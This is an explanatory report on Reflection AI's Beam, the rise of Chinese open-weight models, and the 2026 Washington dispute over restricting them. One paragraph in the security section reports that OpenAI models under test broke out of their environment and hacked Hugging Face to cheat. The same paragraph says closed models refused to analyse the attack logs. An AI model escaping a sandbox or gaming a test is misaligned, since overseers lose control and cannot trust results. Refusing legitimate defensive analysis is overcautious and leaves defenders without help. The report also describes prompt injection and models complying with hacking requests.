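# Beam and the October 2026 Western push to counter Chinese open-weight models

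## Open-weight models and China's lead before October 2026

On 5 October 2026 the American startup Reflection AI unveiled Beam, its first open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The French company Mistral followed a day later with a preview of Mistral Large 4. In *海外开源模型重新提速*, written for the Chinese technology outlet InfoQ, 褚 (2026) pointed out that both firms measured themselves against the same Chinese rivals, GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. Two years earlier the obvious rival would have been the American company Meta's Llama.

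### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A language model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights hold most of what the model has learned. American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Customers can use these closed models, such as GPT and Claude, through an app or a programming interface (API), but they don't get a copy. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

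Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open-weight AI, though the press often uses the terms interchangeably. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes open-source developers as also releasing their code and training data. Researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose. Almost no model meets the usual definition, the Open Source Initiative's, which requires an account of the model's data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that organizations should be wary of models whose origins they cannot fully examine, since "we might not know what's in there".

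With downloaded weights, a bank can run a model on its own machines so that no customer record leaves the building, and a trading firm can train the model further on data it would never send to a supplier. Olson (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios article published on the eve of Beam's release, that hedge funds and trading firms are keen to do this, and that a weaker open model combined with good company data can in some situations match the most expensive systems. However, hardware limits which models users can run themselves. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a leading capability index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored twenty-three points below it.

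Most users therefore rent the model from a host, a company that runs the weights on its own chips and charges by the token (a unit of text, often part of a word). The owner of a closed model decides who may sell it and at what price, but any company with the chips can offer an open-weight model. Because these hosts offer the same model, one that charges much more than its hardware and electricity cost will lose customers to one that charges less. A developer that also sells access faces the same pressure. This competition reduces hosts' and developers' profit margins but not the underlying cost of computing, so prices can still rise. DeepSeek raised its list prices on 16 August 2026, multiplying the charge for output by between 2.3 and 4.6. Mozilla records this as the first such rise by an open developer.

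A company may give away a model that was expensive to build because it lacks the computing capacity to serve every user itself. Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup behind Kimi, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. US export controls have restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that scarce computing makes open release more attractive. Other companies can then run the model in their own data centers for users Moonshot could not serve, and Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and API access.

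### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Four Chinese developers appear throughout this report: DeepSeek, which gives its models its own name; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which makes Qwen; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM. Other developers include MiniMax and much larger companies such as Tencent, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi. Nearly all the leading Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its total size suggests.

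Meta popularized open-weight language models with Llama in 2023. Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, believes America still had the best open-weight model when Llama 3 came out, and that DeepSeek's V3 was the turning point. The wider public noticed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering.

R1 led other Chinese companies to share more of their work. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, Baidu and Moonshot moved from mostly closed models toward open release between February and July 2025, while Zhipu and Alibaba began to publish engineering tools along with their weights. Hugging Face is the American website where most developers post and download open models, so it can track both directly. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Baidu went from no releases on the site in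 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold. A November 2025 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads over the preceding year. By March 2026 other developers had built more than 113,000 models on top of Qwen, and Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined.

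褚 collected Western competitors' explanations for China's lead. Laskin says American AI companies earned their money by selling API access, so they had no strong commercial reason to keep giving away their best models, whereas in China an open ecosystem had industrial and strategic value of its own. Laskin adds that the Chinese labs made little money until recently. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, credits engineering. He says the top Chinese labs have less computing power than the American giants but more than Mistral, use as much of the internet's data as they can, and have turned producing new versions into an industrial routine. Both executives were raising or spending large sums to catch up, so it is convenient for them to believe that the Chinese labs had more resources and better incentives. Their explanation also fits what Chan says about chips, at least on the incentives.

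In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model for long agentic tasks, which involve many steps with tools. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 17 July, the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. (Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives the date as 16 July, possibly because of the time difference.) K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8-Max the same month. American and South Korean chip shares fell sharply after K3's launch, and an argument about Chinese models began in Washington.

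K3 was very good, though not the best model available. On benchmarks that Moonshot published, it generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked first at its debut on the Frontend Code Arena, where developers vote blind between pieces of website code. Mozilla gives its rating there as 1679 Elo, with the lead in six of seven categories. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 88.3 against Sol's 88.8. It trailed Fable 5 by 81.2 to 86.6 on a test of real software repairs and by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. Developers ran most of these tests on their own models, so a gap of half a point means little. The gap in knowledge work is harder to dismiss, and Moonshot concedes that K3's conversational polish still lags.

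By 1 September, closed models held the top four places on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and open models held the next four.

### Who was using them

The usage figures that circulated in the autumn of 2026 come from three American companies, and each measures something different.

OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that it served more than five million developers by December 2025. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five models with the most weekly tokens there in mid-July 2026 were all Chinese and open-weight. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Mozilla found that eight of the marketplace's top ten models for August were open-weight, seven of them Chinese-built. The investor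 Tunguz put the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1% in one snapshot, counting only models whose status was known. These figures cover only developers who use a marketplace where comparing prices is easy. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that these developers were replacing expensive models with cheap open ones for easier tasks, and that the volume of Chinese models rose sevenfold from March to August.

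According to Hugging Face, Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads from its site over roughly the year to March 2026, the largest share of any country. But download counts measure how often a model's files are copied, not how much the model is used. A host may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated testing system may download the same small model every night without ever querying it. Hugging Face warns that such systems inflate the counts for small models. Most downloads are of small models. The median in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times as large. The 41% share is therefore good evidence that developers had taken to building on Chinese models, but it is a poor measure of how much the biggest ones were used.

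China also leads in other download counts, but the size of its lead depends on what is counted. Shah (2025), in *China surpasses US in open-source AI market, MIT study reveals*, reported that China had 17.1% of downloads over a year and the United States had 15.8%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives shares of 44.2% and 27.9%, but only for popular new models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models for American readers, covers derivatives as well as downloads.

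Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that applications use to call AI models. Its figures come closer to real use because the traffic comes from software in operation. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), citing Vercel's September index, reported that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The figures for the months between are given below, with the earlier ones taken from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and its successor.

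| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway kept rising into the autumn and was above 70% by 19 October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). DeepSeek accounts for much of the early rise, having gone from under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to a quarter in July, while Google fell from nearly 40% to 11%. According to a method note in the July index, Vercel counts only four labs as open-weight, all of them Chinese companies that serve their own models at scale (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). This excludes Qwen and every American open model, so the open-weight share is, if anything, too low, and it tracks the rise of those four companies.

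However, Olson reported the day before Beam appeared that open-weight models had at times accounted for most of the usage on platforms that serve many models, but that executives and analysts estimated their share of enterprise use, where spending is far higher, to be small.

Both can be true because they concern different customers. A large company usually signs a contract with Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider and sends its requests directly, so none of that traffic passes through OpenRouter or Vercel. Even on Vercel's gateway, large companies were slower than other customers to adopt open-weight models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that only about one in eight enterprise customers ran an open-weight model there in June, when such models already accounted for 29% of the tokens.

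In August, open-weight models had 56% of tokens but 14% of spending, while closed models had 44% of tokens and 86% of spending. Vaughan-Nichols calculated from these shares that a closed-model token cost about 7.8 times as much on average. A company that moves its bulk summarizing to DeepSeek and keeps its hardest programming on Claude will get most of its tokens from an open-weight model but spend most of its money on a closed one. In July, Anthropic received 65% of all spending on the gateway with 30% of the tokens.

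In Mozilla's survey of developers, carried out with the research firm SlashData, more respondents used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, which Mozilla attributes to the tooling.

It is unclear how far to trust this evidence. Vercel and OpenRouter earn their money from customers who switch between models, Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and the Axios claim relies on unnamed people and includes no figure. The traffic counts also leave out companies that run downloaded weights on their own servers, so they understate open-model use by an unknown amount. Lambert (2026), who maintains a public dashboard of such data, calls all the measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* Lambert had seen no breakdown by type of model from big clouds such as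 Amazon's and Microsoft's, which probably carry a large share of the traffic. The figures do support the conclusion that by August 2026 Chinese open models had won much of the cheap, high-volume work but little of the revenue. The first sign of a change in revenue came in July, when Moonshot and Z.ai supplied more than 90% of the growth in open-weight spending, with models that cost over eleven times DeepSeek's rate per token.

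### How far behind, and how much cheaper

In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research organization that measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted a growth curve to each group and found that the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months and that of open models every 3.9 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of the closed models' doubling time, so at any given moment closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as open models could. By this estimate, an open contemporary of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, would have had a horizon of about 7 hours.

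If both growth rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. A simplified fit is weak support for that projection, and Mozilla does not predict it. It says the gap "resets every release cycle", with a closed lab pulling ahead each time open models get close. Opus 4.6 was also an old model by then, since Anthropic was selling Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in July. Still, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months using a combined index of many benchmarks, and the two estimates are close enough to make four months a fair figure for general ability that summer.

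The lag could be much longer for particular abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text.

The price gap between open and closed models varies even more widely. Mozilla compares list prices at the top of the market, where the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index at 60% of the price, and two points below Fable 5 at 30% of the price. The gap is much larger among the cheapest models. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the average price per token on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic's least expensive model, Haiku 4.5, cost just over two thirds of that average.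 Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. His figure describes giving easy work to a small model and would be badly wrong as a comparison of Kimi K3 with Fable 5.

Customers were paying less per token. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from the expense-management company Ramp showing that the price fell 41% from March to September. On Vercel's gateway, the average price dropped 13.6% in July and another 23.2% in August, the latter reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Vercel found that the July average would hardly have changed if customers had kept using June's mix of models. They paid less because they had moved to cheaper models, including some closed ones. Most of OpenAI's added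 volume in July went to GPT-5-Nano, its budget model.

A low price per token also does not always mean a low price per task, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Moonshot's earlier K2.5. By the end of July, its requests on the gateway used as many tokens as those of Claude Opus 4.8.

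## Trump, "global standards" and the Washington dispute over Chinese models

The phrase "global standards" comes from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The Plan calls for "leading open models founded on American values". In the next sentence, it predicts that open models, from any country, "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research", and gives this as the reason for their "geostrategic value". Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* reprints the whole passage. An AFP story that SpaceDaily carried in December 2025 combined the two sentences to say that models with American values could become global standards, leaving out the limits to academic research and some areas of business.

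In two reports of his remarks on Chinese AI, Trump talked about money and winning and did not mention global standards. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's models had set off a $1 trillion fall in American shares, he told House Republicans that the release was a "wake-up call" for American industry. Nolan reports in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* that he also thought it "a positive" that China might have found a faster and cheaper way to build AI, and hoped American companies could do the same instead of "spending billions and billions". On 29 July 2026, during the dispute over Kimi K3, he said that the government was studying AI rules but would not regulate so heavily that China caught up, and that whoever won AI would win the future, according to a paraphrase on the website of Hong Kong's Phoenix Television (凤凰网, *Kimi K3引美担忧，黄仁勋为开放权重AI模型辩护，特朗普发声*, 2026).

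Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the Plan's support for open models as unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from American openness. The practical measures were modest. The White House let developers decide whether to release their models. It proposed a financial market for computing power, so that startups could buy it without signing multi-year contracts, and asked the Commerce Department to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. It also backed a pilot program that gives academics computing time. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and had helped the research institute Ai2 with its submission to the Plan, pointed out that this program spreads small amounts over many researchers and so does not provide a way to build a great open model. He also took the Plan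 as a sign that a ban on Qwen or DeepSeek was unlikely any time soon.

### From free models to influence

The argument behind the phrase is that developers build on models that are free and easy to modify, and come to depend on those models once their products work. The country that supplies a model would then gain influence over the people who use the products built on it. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicts that the models developers build on "will become the underlying infrastructure for the world's AI systems".

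Developers do build on free models. PBS reported in the spring of 2026 that the San Francisco startup Anysphere had acknowledged basing the latest product from its popular coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. According to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), the food delivery company DoorDash plans to move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they are far cheaper, while keeping its most sensitive work with an American provider.

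It is less clear that they then come to depend on the model. On Vercel's gateway, Google lost most of its share to rivals such as DeepSeek within three months, and customers who can leave Google that quickly can presumably leave DeepSeek too. A company that rents a model through a gateway may have to do little more than change a setting and check that the answers are still good enough. Switching takes more work if the company has trained the model further on its own data, because it has to repeat that training on the replacement and test the result. But it can reuse the data, which is often the harder part to obtain.

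The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is more pessimistic. It compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The committees argue that models are worse, because developers can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from, and that replacing them can take months of work. They seem right that the models are hard to trace. But months of engineering is much less work than rebuilding a phone network, and a company that doesn't know it is using a Chinese model is not obviously under Chinese influence.

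A model's maker has no remote control over weights that others have downloaded. Moonshot's weights would keep working if Moonshot closed, and a company that runs them on American hardware sends no data to China. American closed models are more exposed to a remote shutdown. On 12 June 2026 a Commerce Department export-control directive forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, as five Democratic senators complained in a letter that Gioino describes. Fable 5 was back on sale by July, but no government could have shut down a model this way if it was already on its users' servers.

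A supplier can still exert influence by cutting off supply. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Gioino that a company that had built its software around Chinese AI "could wake up one day" to find that Beijing had cut off the updates. Chinese officials were reportedly debating limits on foreign access to their best models. Such a company would still have the last version and could move to another developer's next one. It would be in serious trouble only if nobody else made a comparable open model, and in the summer of 2026 hardly anyone outside China did. One good American or European open model would therefore greatly weaken this part of the argument.

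Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official, points out that a large American cloud provider would have to accept terms its customers might never see. The licence gives Moonshot legal power over hosts, which most users rent from, but no technical power over the model.

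A model's training can also be a source of influence. A Chinese model running in Ohio may still give answers that deny the Tiananmen Square massacre or present Beijing's territorial claims as settled fact. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, has found that alignment with Beijing's positions increases with each new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. This matters little to a company summarizing invoices but more to one building a search engine or a tutor.

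The privacy association IAPP compares open models to standards in the usual sense, such as rival railway rules and alternating versus direct current, and argues that whoever pioneers the winning standard wins in the long run. The comparison is loose, because an appliance built for one kind of current may fail on the other, whereas Vercel's customers swap one language model for another all the time. Kyle Chan makes the point better in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), arguing that the race is partly about who uses the models and how, and that a Chinese model with something like 90% of the capability at a fraction of the price will win users. The House report also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is decent evidence of what some people in China hope for, but it doesn't show that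 the binding works.

### The security case

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* sets out the charges against Chinese models. CAISI had published five reports on them since January 2025. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Chinese models were also more susceptible to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

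The CrowdStrike result is the strangest of these and perhaps the most worrying, since a programmer would have no reason to expect it. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could plausibly damage its work on tasks related to them by accident, so the result need not be sabotage. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) says American officials were also looking for deliberate back doors, but reports that summer still described these only as a possibility.

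Other dangers come with open weights from any country. Once a developer has released a model, it can't withdraw it, patch it or see who is using it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that users can quickly remove a model's safeguards, and the House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. The refusal rates CAISI measures therefore describe a model as released, before an attacker modifies it. An American open model as capable as Kimi K3 would carry the same risks and, if anything, would give attackers a second option.

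Both sides found support in an incident that July. While OpenAI was testing some of its models with their safeguards turned off, the models broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to cheat on the test. Uren expected open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks before long. But when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with closed commercial models, the models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so none of its sensitive data left the company. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

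On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking abilities and found them well below those of other frontier models. But in September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which had been thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees cite that report and breaches at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A US ban would not have affected either, since the weights were available everywhere.

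### The summer of 2026

The Trump administration had already considered acting against Chinese models and decided not to. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively have barred Americans from accessing them without a licence. It also circulated draft rules that treated their models as a supply-chain problem. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to protect innovation from regulation blocked all four.

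Trade diplomacy also held back restrictions on Chinese firms. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Busan in October 2025, the Commerce Department paused export-control actions affecting China, according to Koren's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. By June 2026 a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained to the Malay Mail (2026) that trade policy was "overshadowing" a national security tool.

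Semafor reported in July that Reflection and other American open-model companies had pitched the administration a new framework for open-source models, which started rumors of an executive order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told reporters that the president's vision required "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", and a senior official did not rule out further action on China. Reflection had not yet released a model, and it had a stake in how any such framework treated its Chinese rivals.

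Kimi K3 arrived in the middle of this and nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collects the first reactions, which had little in common. David Sacks, Trump's former AI policy chief and still an outside adviser, warned against American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, questioned the $1 trillion that American companies were spending and wanted Congress to investigate.

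On 20 July Axios reported signs that the administration might ban the leading Chinese models. Some of the officials who had stopped the 2025 proposals, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and the national security hawks had become more vocal. One person familiar with the discussions described a "slower and more durable" approach of procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models. An outright ban was less likely, partly because, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out, a ban on files that anyone can download is nearly impossible to enforce.

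Sacks accused the leading closed labs, meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One of Axios' sources said every three to five months such labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. On 22 July, a group of 179 startups wrote to the administration that a ban would work as "a tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides over*.

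### The distillation accusations

That week the administration settled on a narrower complaint, that Chinese labs were secretly distilling American models on a huge scale without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers everywhere use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had made the general accusation in an April memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot by name of building "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, and officials said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. He also alleged, according to The Express Tribune (2026), that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

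Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summarized the policy as "open source is not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described this as a way to act against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general. Small or authorized distillation would count as normal development, while distillation through fake accounts or in breach of a company's terms would count as theft.

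There is good evidence that Chinese labs have collected outputs from American models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see their own traffic, both accused them of it earlier in 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI's disclosure described DeepSeek employees writing code to collect outputs automatically and using disguised third-party services to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

The claim about Kimi K3 was harder to check because in July it rested mainly on officials' statements. Asia Times reported that Bessent told Fox Business Washington would investigate whether the leading Chinese models had been built this way, which suggests that the case was still open. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Moonshot denied that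 distillation explained K3's performance. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* points out that China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation outright while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

Even if Moonshot did copy Fable, that may not be why K3 was good. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think its performance could be "explained away by distillation". His view deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important as training methods changed, and Chan argued that distillation alone could not explain how narrow the gap had become.

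*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced new defenses that, by the company's own figures, cut the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. This may eventually help show how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as the accusers believe, the defenses should weaken the next Chinese models. But the United States has also limited Chinese labs' use of advanced computing outside China, which may delay new models from Z.ai and Moonshot, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026), so it will be hard to separate the two effects.

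### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Mistral, Andreessen Horowitz and Reflection. They argued that open weights let a hospital or factory use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and allow many outside researchers to look for flaws. They acknowledged that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. On distillation, they wanted targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying, not sweeping rules against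 the technique.

The letter does not mention China, although the argument in Washington was about Chinese models. This omission made the letter easy to sign both for companies that wanted to keep using Kimi and for those, such as Reflection, that hoped to replace it with an American model.

Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's business largely predicts its position: Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public and needed to show that people would pay for their models. This fits Nvidia and Anthropic well, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's signature unless OpenAI judged that staying out would look worse.

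Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused because he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true," he wrote in a reply quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic has a clear commercial interest, but his objection has merit regardless. In the Hugging Face episode, a defender benefited from an open model, but that is only one case, and the signatories offered no estimate of how often attackers benefit.

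Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also lobbied in person. He met members of both parties on 28 July and visited the White House the next day, when Trump made his remarks about overregulation. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, found Huang's case very persuasive and, according to 凤凰网, doubted that anyone could put the genie back in the bottle.

### Restrict, subsidize or leave alone

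Few supporters of restrictions defended a sudden ban. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that one would fail because nobody can recall downloaded weights and because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allies. It proposes that the government test every important Chinese model and publish the results quickly, at a cost of about $60 million a year. Commerce could then use its supply-chain powers to stop American companies from hosting particular models. It used those powers to prohibit the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and to restrict a whole class of Chinese technology in connected cars in 2025. Targeting hosts is sensible because a regulator can find a cloud provider much more easily than a downloaded file. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would go further and require safety tests of all models, including American ones,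 which addresses the worry about misuse better than a rule based on nationality.

The case for subsidy starts from the reasons companies give for using Chinese models. Bresnick attributes the models' popularity to their price and how easy they are to adapt, and thinks the United States has to compete on both. The House committees later also called for an American alternative. Subsidy would remove most of Beijing's leverage over updates without taking anything away from American startups. But nobody in the dispute proposed enough money to solve the problem. A leading open model is expensive to train, and its developer gives away what it would normally sell.

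Opponents of restricting open models argue that the closed labs are the bigger danger. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalizing open models would favor closed systems and let other countries take the lead in open ones. Startups would pay more, and foreign companies would keep using Kimi. This argument is convincing against general restrictions on open models, but less so against restrictions on Chinese models in a defense contractor's software, where the burden of using something else is small compared with the possible harm.

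### What Washington did

The administration mostly left open models alone, and then started to remove Chinese ones from government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which the government can examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for this process in early August and stated explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). They did not plan to publish the document. The framework could do little about Kimi or Qwen, because it relies on companies that want the American government's goodwill. Chan told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

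The accusations became more formal in September, when the FBI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory alleging "industrial-scale" theft of trade secrets by Chinese firms, Lyngaas reported in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. But as of Zhou's review on 15 October, ten days after Beam appeared, the government had neither put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation nor banned Chinese models from commercial use.

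Congress was working on narrower rules. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers or any model substantially derived from them. Neither had become law by mid-October. The provisions on derived models could matter most, because an American company that built its product on Qwen would lose its government customers. Many companies would rather switch models than run two versions.

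The executive branch acted first. It ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, and it recently imposed sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry protested against both measures on 21 October. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), which reported the protest, describes the order only briefly and does not name the sanctioned companies. Private American companies could still download Kimi K3 and build on it, but those hoping to sell to the government now had a reason to look for an American model.

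## Why Reflection was called the "DeepSeek of the West"

Reflection began promising such a model in October 2025, a year before it had one to offer, and got its nickname in between. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), published on 22 June, cites The Wall Street Journal in reporting that some investors had called the company the "DeepSeek of the West". The phrase dates from late March 2026 or earlier, when Shopifreaks' *Reflection seeks $2.5B raise at $25B valuation* (2026) also attributed it to investors in an item on the company's fundraising talks. Neither account names an investor, so the phrase can be traced back only as far as the Journal. Reflection was raising money at the time, and its shareholders had an obvious reason to compare it to a famous success.

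Reflection was compared to DeepSeek before it was called the "DeepSeek of the West". In October 2025, The New York Times wrote that Reflection was betting it could create a Western equivalent of DeepSeek, according to de Sa-Mota's *AI model start-up Reflection AI raises $2B* (2025). The same week, TBPN Digest titled an interview with Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025). Heath's *Inside Reflection* (2026) introduced the company as the lab "coming for DeepSeek".

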